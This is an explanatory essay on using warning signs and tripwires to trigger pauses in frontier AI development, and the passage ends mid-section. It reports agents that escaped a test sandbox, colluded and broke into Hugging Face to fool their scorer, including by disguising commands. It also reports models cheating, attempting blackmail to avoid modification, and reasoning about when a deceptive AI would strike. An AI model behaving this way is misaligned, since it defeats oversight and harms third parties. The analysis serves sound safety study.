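# Warning Signs as Triggers for Pausing AI Development

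## How a warning sign is supposed to lead to a pause

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, and the most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Some researchers expect later models to help people make biological weapons, break into computer networks on a large scale, or escape human control. Others doubt this or think it is a long way off. A popular plan for dealing with this disagreement is to continue development for now, watch for signs of serious danger, and pause only if one appears. A *pause* is a temporary stop to some stated part of AI training, testing, internal use or release. The plan is a *theory of change*, an account of the steps by which an action or event leads to a desired outcome.

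People who disagree about much else support making restrictions on AI development depend on warning signs. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked governments for policies that "automatically trigger" at capability milestones, so that requirements tighten if AI advances quickly and relax if it slows. Developers have also written conditional pauses into their own rules. When Holden Karnofsky wrote a primer on the subject for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they intended to have one. Karnofsky thought part of the appeal was that people didn't first have to agree on how soon the danger would arrive. Those who think it is close can expect protections soon, while those who think it is remote can expect little more than testing.

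Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among those who have since built on the idea. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he has suggested checkpoints, where a model that reaches a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. Denar's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*, a Macedonian report drawing on Bloomberg, reports that on 30 November 2026 he also asked for the US government to have the power to halt any model that becomes too powerful to control easily.

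Outside the companies, the same expectation is looser. The essay *Warning shots* says many people assume that governments will do nothing about large-scale AI risk until an AI system causes a disaster. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* reports that many of the writer's allies in the AI safety movement say all one can do is hope for such a disaster. Both writers think this is a bad plan.

### Tripwires and warning shots

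A *tripwire* is an observable condition, chosen in advance and paired with a stated response. The term entered the field through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes developers testing an AI system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. Bostrom listed tripwires among the ways to limit what a machine can do, alongside sealing it off from the outside world.

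Bostrom used "tripwire" for a safeguard around one machine, but policy writers later applied the word to a promise that people in a company or a government have to carry out, perhaps years after they made it and with money at stake. Such a promise is usually called an *if-then commitment*. If a model shows capability X, protections Y must be in place, and work waits until they are. In a paper that circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in 2024, Bengio and colleagues urged AI companies to make if-then commitments. Karnofsky's primer then explained the idea using a "tripwire capability", in his example the ability to talk a novice through producing a weapon of mass destruction. He wrote that a company that cannot protect such a model should neither release it nor even store it, and that this likely means pausing development when there are signs that the tripwire is near. The pause is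 therefore a fallback, and if the protections are ready in time, development can continue even after a model reaches the tripwire.

A *warning shot* is an event short of catastrophe that people could take as evidence of much greater danger from AI. It is unplanned, and no one has agreed in advance how to respond, so its route to a pause is political. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an exploratory forum post, starts from the observation that governments tend to regulate after the fact and find it hard to justify acting on abstract, improbable technical risks. After a visible failure, officials would be responding to a real event rather than a scenario, and measures that had looked politically impossible, including pauses, might at least become open to discussion. The post quotes an earlier statement by Amodei that makes a similar point, that far stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence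 of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) is a fairly pure example of using a warning sign to argue for a pause. Sanders called for the pause in the title and opened with messages that OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exchanged during a hacking incident that summer. No rule written before the incident linked it to a pause, so Sanders made that link himself and hoped readers would too.

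People doubted this version before most of the events now cited for it had happened. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, compared the hoped-for event to a fire alarm, which makes it socially safe to react, and argued that AI would come with no such alarm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, circulated the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), and people have used "fire alarm" in this sense ever since.

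People writing a tripwire can think calmly, but they have to guess which ability will matter, and Karnofsky concedes that the most important risks may be ones that get little attention today. The warning-shot version doesn't require that foresight, but it leaves the decision until everyone involved is frightened or defensive or has a product to protect. Danny Sawyer of Google had this problem in mind when he signed a letter from AI developers about pacing automated research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

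Some proposals fall between tripwires and unplanned warning shots. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding now how to respond to incidents that nobody can specify yet, before panic and self-interest set in. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has published a framework for tracking warning shots and reporting them to policymakers, introduced in IST's *Q&A* (2026). Both proposals seem to be attempts to apply some of the advance planning of a tripwire to unplanned events, and they may be more realistic than tripwires if too many things could go wrong to list.

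### The six links

In either version, a good outcome needs six things to happen.

1. A signal comes before irreversible harm. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, the rest of the chain has nothing to work on.
2. Someone detects the signal and discloses it. Engineers may overlook it in their logs, or find it and keep it inside the company.
3. People read it as a sign of wider danger. The rival reading is always that one system had one fault, and the developer has since fixed it.
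4. Those able to stop decide to stop. They are mostly executives who would have to delay a product, or officials who would need the legal power to order a delay.
5. Rivals stop too. Joe Benton, who resigned from a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped: if their companies stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place". Choe, in *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM*, quotes him.
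6. Developers use the time well, and work restarts only on sound conditions. A *restart condition* sets out what they must show before paused work may resume. Amodei's own argument for slowing down includes this link, since the extra year or two he hopes for would reduce the risk only if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) comes closest to a worked-out design for getting from a warning sign to a pause, and Lawfare calls it the most developed pause proposal. It has five steps. Developers or outside testers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails these tests, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers are notified and pause their own similar work. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it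 failed and puts precautions in place. Everyone resumes only after certain safety thresholds are met.

Unlike the six links, the scheme has no separate step for interpretation. It settles in advance what a failed test means, which is most of the attraction of a tripwire. It also assumes that testing will reveal the ability before the ability does damage. But someone still has to decide what counts as failing, and Alaga and Schuett leave this open, calling it one of the most important and most difficult parts of the design. They want a high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid passing dangerous models. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that AI labs should pause if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" turned up. Those experts could still disagree about whether an actual test result met that condition.

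### What six links do to the odds

The number of links matters because their probabilities multiply. Write p₁ for the probability that the first link holds, p₂ for the probability that the second holds given that the first has, and so on. The probability that the whole chain holds is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

If each of the six links holds with probability 0.9 given the ones before it, the whole chain holds with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. At 0.7 per link, the probability falls to about 0.12. Even odds for the chain require about 0.89 per link. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that a plan can consist entirely of likely steps and still have only about an even chance of working.

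Because the probabilities of the links multiply, strengthening a weak link can raise the overall probability far more than strengthening a strong one. Raising a link from 0.9 to 1 increases the overall probability by a ninth, while raising one from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles it. Even an excellent test for dangerous capabilities adds little to the overall probability if rivals will almost certainly carry on anyway.

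The six probabilities in this calculation are conditional, however. Someone who estimates each one as if the links were independent will tend to underestimate the chance that the chain holds, because one strong event could make several links more likely at once. An incident alarming enough to persuade the public is also more likely to persuade executives and their competitors. If each link has a probability of 0.7 and such an event raises the third, fourth and fifth to 0.95, the probability that the chain holds rises from about 0.12 to about 0.29.

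There may also be more than one warning sign, each with its own chance of leading to a pause. If three independent warnings each have a 0.12 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly 0.31. But they would hardly be independent, since the same companies and governments would face each one, and people who have ignored one warning may find the next easier to ignore. A warning can also do some good even if the process fails at a late step. For example, a company that stops alone to repair its monitoring has better monitoring afterwards.

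### Kinds of signal, kinds of stop

"Warning sign" covers at least four different things, and they put strain on different links.

Test results are well suited to serve as tripwires because people can define the triggering result beforehand and can run the test before a model does any damage. However, the developer may be the only one who sees the results. Bengio and colleagues also point out that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

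Another kind of warning sign is a system observed doing something alarming without causing much harm, as in the hacking incident that Sanders wrote about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei granted that there was little tangible damage but argued that more capable systems behaving the same way could do far more. This inference is an example of the third link, and someone who rejects it would see the incident only as a contained security breach.

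Real harm needs less explaining than other warning signs. *Warning shots* cites Chernobyl and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the sort of event people are waiting for, and calls it grim that anyone should hope for one. Harm on that scale is hard to hide, though people may still argue over whether AI caused it. The problem is in the first link, because the harm may come too late or be too large to recover from.

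The last kind of sign is social, such as staff speaking out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same week as Benton, saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the Associated Press that this "lit a fire under the industry". A resignation is public from the start, so disclosure is not a problem, but outsiders can check little of what prompted it. It is perhaps the closest of the four to Yudkowsky's fire alarm, since its main effect is to show others that it is acceptable to worry openly.

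Pauses also vary in what they stop. The mildest response is to hold back a release, which helps against misuse by customers but doesn't address what a model might do inside the company, where agents can already cause trouble during a test.

A stop to internal use goes further. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include such a stop, which for 60 to 90 days would bar companies from using their newest models to train the next ones. It would apply routinely, whether or not there was a warning sign.

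Stopping a training run keeps the model from becoming more capable for a while. Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer stop training, including fine-tuning, both the model that failed and similar models. The developer would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and withhold related research.

The largest stop would cover all frontier AI development. An open letter of March 2023 asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The campaign group PauseAI wants a *halt*, an open-ended stop to advancing frontier AI, enforced across developers and countries, although campaigners usually call this a pause too. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* proposes achieving it by treaty or through the few firms that dominate the supply of AI chips, without waiting for a warning sign. In October 2026, a group of more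 than two dozen researchers proposed replacing the production of chips that can train new models with chips that can only run existing ones, for perhaps ten years, as two of them explain in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

By comparison, in the same November essay Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying a new model by at least six weeks. He called that very significant, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One company can delay a model that long whatever its rivals do, but it cannot bring about a ten-year stop to training on its own, so the fifth link matters far more to anyone who wants such a stop.

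## Whether warning signs will come early enough

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how fast people can respond as well as on what the AI does. A sign that appears a month before disaster may be early enough for a company that can stop a training run in days but nearly useless to a legislature. Judging whether warnings will come in time therefore requires estimating both how long before irreversible harm a clear sign is likely to appear and how long the response will take.

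### Why weaker systems might reveal the danger first

People hope for early warning signs largely because AI abilities have mostly grown gradually. A model that can break into a hospital's network will probably come after one that can break into a badly defended test server, and people who see the weaker model can prepare for the stronger one. The best-known measurements fit this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gives them tasks that people have also completed and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In its original chart, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is very fast, but people can extrapolate the trend.

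Weaker systems should also be worse at hiding their misbehaviour. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists clumsy examples that researchers have already caught. Anthropic's Claude models cheated on coding problems, an OpenAI model tried to overwrite its successor, and other models attempted blackmail in laboratory tests to avoid modification. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people dismissed these incidents. Still, the incidents show that misconduct can be visible in systems too weak to do much damage with it. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 arguably belongs on the same list.

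Sheer numbers help too, because developers run a great many copies of each model. If each run has a probability p of visible misconduct, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of showing a fault, a million independent runs give a 63 per cent chance of at least one case, and ten million make a case almost certain. A fault too rare for any test to find could therefore appear in ordinary use, quite possibly where it does little harm. But the runs may not be independent. Copies of a model share the same training, so if one copy behaves well because it is a bad time to misbehave, the others probably will too.

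### A system with reason to wait

Bostrom called this possibility the *treacherous turn* in *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI system has aims that its developers would reject, and understands its situation well enough to predict that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. While the system is weak, good behaviour serves those aims, because it keeps the system running and gets it more access. The system pursues its aims openly only once nobody can stop it. Until then, its developers see each model behave better than the last and conclude from this record that smarter systems are safer.

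A clean record would be very weak evidence that a system is well-meaning. If a well-meaning system passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time and a patient, ill-meaning one passes 98 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is well-meaning by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Someone who started at even odds would still be close to even. A failure would double the odds that the system is ill-meaning, but failures would be rare.

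The argument assumes that the system will be patient, but early systems may not be. If a failed attempt ends its chances, a system does better to act now whenever its chance of achieving its aims by acting now (q) is greater than its chance of achieving them by staying quiet and waiting (r). In Bostrom's scenario r is high, because the system expects to grow stronger and keep its aims. But developers replace their models often, and a model that expects a successor with different aims has a low r. If q were 5 per cent and r were 2 per cent, the model would do better to act now, and 19 times in 20 it would fail and give people a very clear warning. A system that badly overestimates q would also act too soon. Early warning therefore depends heavily on whether models become good judges of their own chances before or after they acquire aims worth hiding.

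Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems may cause accidents, but they doubt that these would alert people to the danger of superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", so a disaster that humanity survives will almost certainly have come from a much less capable AI. If a terrorist used such an AI to make a bioweapon, companies could respond that the world now needed a stronger AI to defend against pandemics.

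### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Waiting for the right moment also requires knowing when people are watching. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, against 0.92 for a human baseline. Developers have released several generations of models since, and the newest would probably do at least as well. But the researchers asked the models outright, and a model that recognises a test when asked may not notice it unprompted, or may notice and behave no differently.

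Testers can look for such suspicions in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this works less well if the model can do a lot of thinking without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written reasoning, managed half of the tasks that take people somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April, the same project had predicted that models could handle tasks longer than 7 minutes this way by 2028 and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. The new estimate is imprecise because Astra completed nearly every task in the test set. It also doesn't show that Astra uses unwritten reasoning to spot tests, but it does make written reasoning a less dependable way to check.

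This problem affects tests of ability less than tests of conduct, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. However, a model can deliberately underperform, which is another reason tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability.

### Progress that outruns the measurements

Even with a fully cooperative model, testers may have trouble keeping up. METR's figures are *time horizons*. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time that a task takes a person, which one can write as

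P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h the chance is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours.

To estimate a model's time horizon, h, testers need tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and by early 2026 they were running out of tasks that models failed. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Someone replying for METR to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* conceded that the suite had too few long tasks and could not accurately measure this model. By August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI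 Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite then in use.

METR published an update on 20 November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". The models did worst on work that required judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff asked them to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. This is mildly reassuring, because research on better AI presumably needs that kind of judgement. However, people have to grade such work by hand, so an improvement might take a while to be noticed.

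Estimates of a model's time horizon also depend on the tasks used to test it. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). If a law had set its trigger at a fixed time horizon, the revision alone could have moved a model above or below it.

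The public also sees the newest models late. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, but not after adding the unreleased ones to the chart. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, thought from her reading that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework.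 If she is right, outsiders learned that Anthropic had crossed it only afterward.

When AI releases come every month or so, people who aren't studying the pace of progress can also miss a change in it. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares the public to a spectator beside a racetrack, who sees much the same blur whether a car is going 150 miles an hour or 400.

### Harm that builds up without an event

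Anthropic's acceleration built up gradually over about a year, and people learned of it from a report. Some harms could arrive in the same way. An organisation might hand one kind of decision to an AI system because the system makes those decisions well, then hand over another, until after some years nobody on the staff could take the work back. Each step might be sensible on its own, and there would be no accident to investigate.

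A harm that grows by 3 per cent a month is 43 per cent larger after a year and has doubled after two, yet no month looks much different from the one before. Such a harm never sets off a trigger that depends on an incident, though it might set off one based on a measured threshold if someone chose the threshold early and kept measuring. But it's hard to say how one would measure a government's dependence on AI advice, for example. A pause is also poorly suited to this kind of harm, because stopping work on the next model doesn't reduce people's reliance on the models they already have.

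A problem can persist even after it causes incidents. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, was still a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases in which *If Anyone Builds It* reports that it led to psychosis and suicide.

### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Even if warning signs come early, people might not act on them. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which is about AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do (AGI), begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported it 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 per cent of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when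 the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He doesn't deny that there will be warning signs, but he claims they will always be open to dispute. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If the people closest to a breakthrough can be that wrong, everyone else will find it even easier to believe that there is plenty of time. Milestones don't settle the matter either, because people can always conclude that the task was easier than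 it looked. A computer's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 showed that AI had advanced, but also that chess was easier for a computer than people had thought.

Yudkowsky suggests a test of whether uncertainty is what keeps a person from acting. The person imagines that everyone else on Earth shares their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agrees on the right policy for that estimate. If acting would then feel easy, a lack of evidence was not what held them back. Yudkowsky also thinks that institutions that handle a problem badly before a shock will usually handle it badly afterwards, which he calls the law of continued failure.

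In *Beyond fire alarms*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2021) replies that even fires don't have fire alarms in Yudkowsky's sense. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing too, and the participant surrounded by actors still stayed put. She thinks real alarms mostly work by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or carrying the authority of someone who decided long ago that everyone must leave when they ring. Groups escape many dangers without such a signal. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and each expression of worry makes the next less embarrassing. One of her examples is the ozone layer. A few scientists raised concerns first, the US National Academy of Sciences published a report in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed.

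Grace argues that embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it, and that people can speed it up. She recommends building alarms on purpose, much like tripwires, by choosing measurable benchmarks before anyone has a stake in the answer and getting bodies with authority to agree on what to do when AI meets them. Despite her more hopeful general argument, she says in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than average and suspects that people will act together too late.

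*AI fire alarm scenarios* falls between the two positions. It gives rough probabilities for various ways that people might notice AI transforming the world. It defines an alarm as roughly anything that makes 90 per cent of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who writes about AI, did at the time. Its author admits making up the probabilities, but the definition is useful because a survey could check whether it had been met.

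The events of 2026 partly support both views. Yudkowsky predicted that there would never be a time before the end when people could act without fear of looking frightened. By the autumn, Amodei was publicly asking for slower development, and Coxon had resigned over the danger without becoming a laughing stock. That looks more like Grace's gradual escalation, in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. But the evidence of danger is as open to dispute as Yudkowsky expected. In November, thezvi took METR's Anthropic study to mean that AI might be less than a year from improving itself with little human help. The same month, Naam used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts behind such fears were badly misleading. Anthropic, meanwhile, completed its stock-market flotation. People have become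 freer to say that they are afraid, but there is little sign of the near-unanimity among researchers that would count as an alarm. Neither essay's view of whether action will come in time has been tested yet.

### How much changes while a law is on its way

Suppose a warning sign appears today, a law responding to it takes 18 months to come into force, and the length of task AI can do keeps doubling every four months. Over those 18 months, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(18/4), or about 23. If AI could do one-hour tasks when legislators began work, it could do tasks of nearly 23 hours by the time the law took effect.

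The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In the table, 165 days is METR's earlier estimate for models since 2023, and twelve months is a slow case for comparison.

| Delay before the response takes effect | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 165 days | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.06 times | 1.04 times | 1.02 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
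| 18 months | 23 times | 10 times | 2.8 times |

The 23 does not mean that danger has increased 23-fold. The horizon describes tasks that a model completes half the time, mostly tasks whose answers a computer can check. Some dangers may also depend on a single skill that takes an expert an hour. Nor do equal multiples represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam adds that at 80 per cent success, the horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the middle or last column may be a better guide to practical ability than the first.

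Even at the fastest rate, a doubling every four months, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows by only about 6 per cent while a company takes ten days to decide. But the company must first learn that it has a decision to make, which can take longer than deciding. METR's study of Anthropic was published 85 days after METR's access began, and at the same rate task length would grow by about 60 per cent in that time.

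The same arithmetic, worked backwards, shows how early a trigger has to come. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. A company that can respond in ten days could wait until the horizon reached about 158 hours, but it might not be able to measure one that long, since this is almost ten times the limit METR gave for its suite in August. If a law takes 18 months, legislators would have to start when the horizon was a little over 7 hours. Testers can measure a horizon of that length fairly well, but legislators would have to act on a model that can do about a day's work and has probably harmed no one.

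## Who sees a warning sign and what they take it to mean

An early warning sign is useful only if somebody notices it, makes it public and persuades other people that it matters. The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents. Hugging Face and the company running the agents both published accounts of it, as did a team of outside investigators.

### How OpenAI found out

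OpenAI was using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to seal off the environment the agents ran in, and it had switched off the safeguards that stop its products from helping with attacks, to see what the models could do without them. Agents got out of the environment, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and others ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

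Hugging Face noticed first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had reached internal datasets and credentials over a weekend. The company had told the police but didn't know which model was behind the agents. It thought somebody had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely downloadable model that had none.

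OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, its staff concluded that the intruders were probably OpenAI's agents, and the company said so publicly the next day.

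OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs, according to the technical report the company published on 26 August. Agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw this and found that the agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have. Responders traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a service shared by OpenAI's research systems. The responders took the service offline and tightened its restrictions, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The activity that led to Hugging Face began the next day.

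So OpenAI staff had seen something odd on at least three occasions. They seem to have treated it mainly as a security fault, and the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts turn out to be unimportant in an ordinary month. But an employee can evidently read an alert without anyone who could act on it learning what it means.

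### What the investigators found in August

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep misbehaving AI under control, to investigate what the agents had done and why. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that about 1,200 agents had been using an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined in.

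The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, a stranger motive than people had assumed. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer and to fail them for cheating. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, and went ahead because they thought the information would help the group.

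The first public account was different. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke in to get the test solutions, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had believed the same. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had badly wrong when she started, including the number of agents and their willingness to fail their own tasks for the sake of the others. So for five weeks, most of the people arguing about what the incident meant were mistaken about the motive and didn't know how many agents had taken part. Three days after the disclosure, several experts said in the TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that the lack of detail made the incident's severity hard to judge.

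METR and Redwood took no payment for their investigation, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI to explain why its staff missed the earlier signals.

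The investigators also found that in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had in some places disguised one command as another. These were small attempts to deceive the scorer, but people reviewing an incident read the same transcripts. If agents did this more thoroughly, the transcripts might no longer be reliable for spotting warning signs.

### Four readings of the same event

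Most of the public argument took place in the first few days. Nate Soares told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WTOP, that people should take the incident as "a warning shot to not make them smarter", which would probably require cooperation between countries. He hoped it would wake up national security officials but wasn't sure it would, and said the next incident might. Theo Bearman, who used to work on AI regulation for the British government, called it "a quintessential warning shot" in comments reported by Common Dreams.

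Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, thinks talk of "rogue" AI gets the cause wrong. Common Dreams quotes her as saying that people confuse autonomy with "faulty reward functions" in a system doing a task it had been told to do and given the access to do. (A reward function is the scoring rule a model is trained to satisfy.) She told Booth that sandboxes, the closed environments used for such tests, are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly sealed off. Khlaaf once audited safety systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect systems from the internet.

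John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was calmer. He said that people have carried out cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that let a model attack a network also let it help defend one. The Associated Press put his comments under its own heading about AI's "growing pains", which describes this reading well enough. On this view, an incident like this is part of the trial and error of a new technology, and the sensible response is to improve the defences.

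The fourth reading is that the disclosure was partly marketing. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and Thickstun observed that investors take the company's stories about dangerous models to mean that its models are powerful. Other sceptics noted that OpenAI had turned off safeguards itself and had little reason to be surprised by the result.

The incident was real, though OpenAI may well have tried to benefit from the story. The suspicion of marketing has some basis, since OpenAI's July notice mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. But Hugging Face had described the attack five days earlier, using a log of more than 17,000 events and without knowing that OpenAI was involved. The August report also described missed alerts and a week in which OpenAI didn't know what had happened, which a company would be unlikely to include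 in marketing.

Thickstun's point about defence is half right in this case. Hugging Face used AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion, and did in hours what would normally take days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it had to use a freely downloadable model.

The August findings support Khlaaf on the set-up. The impossible tasks were a mistake, the isolation failed, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the test. The findings also support Soares, since a badly built test explains why agents could reach Hugging Face but doesn't fully explain why hundreds of them chose to attack it after recognising that they shouldn't. I think the remaining disagreement is about how far the fault was specific to this test. If the same models would behave well under better conditions,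 the right response is to fix the test. If their training has made them tend to cheat whenever a task is hard enough, a better test environment would contain them for a while without removing that tendency.

OpenAI argues in its report that the safeguards on its products would have flagged this behaviour as unsafe. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation run on a separate system that the company does not monitor by default, and unreleased models spend much of their time under evaluation.

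Cotra's reading is the most alarming from anyone with access to the transcripts. Six months before the incident, the publicly known cheating typically involved a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. She writes that the incident feels like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" from that starting point. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She is judging a trend from very few data points, and she says that the opinions are her own, not those of her employer or fellow investigators. She also warns that the incident may be the last warning shot this clear, because later agents could hide their tracks better and companies could paper over what they find.

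People with other aims also found support in the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved the case for open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. He and Soares seem unlikely to support the same response, although both agreed that something serious had happened.

### When incidents become familiar

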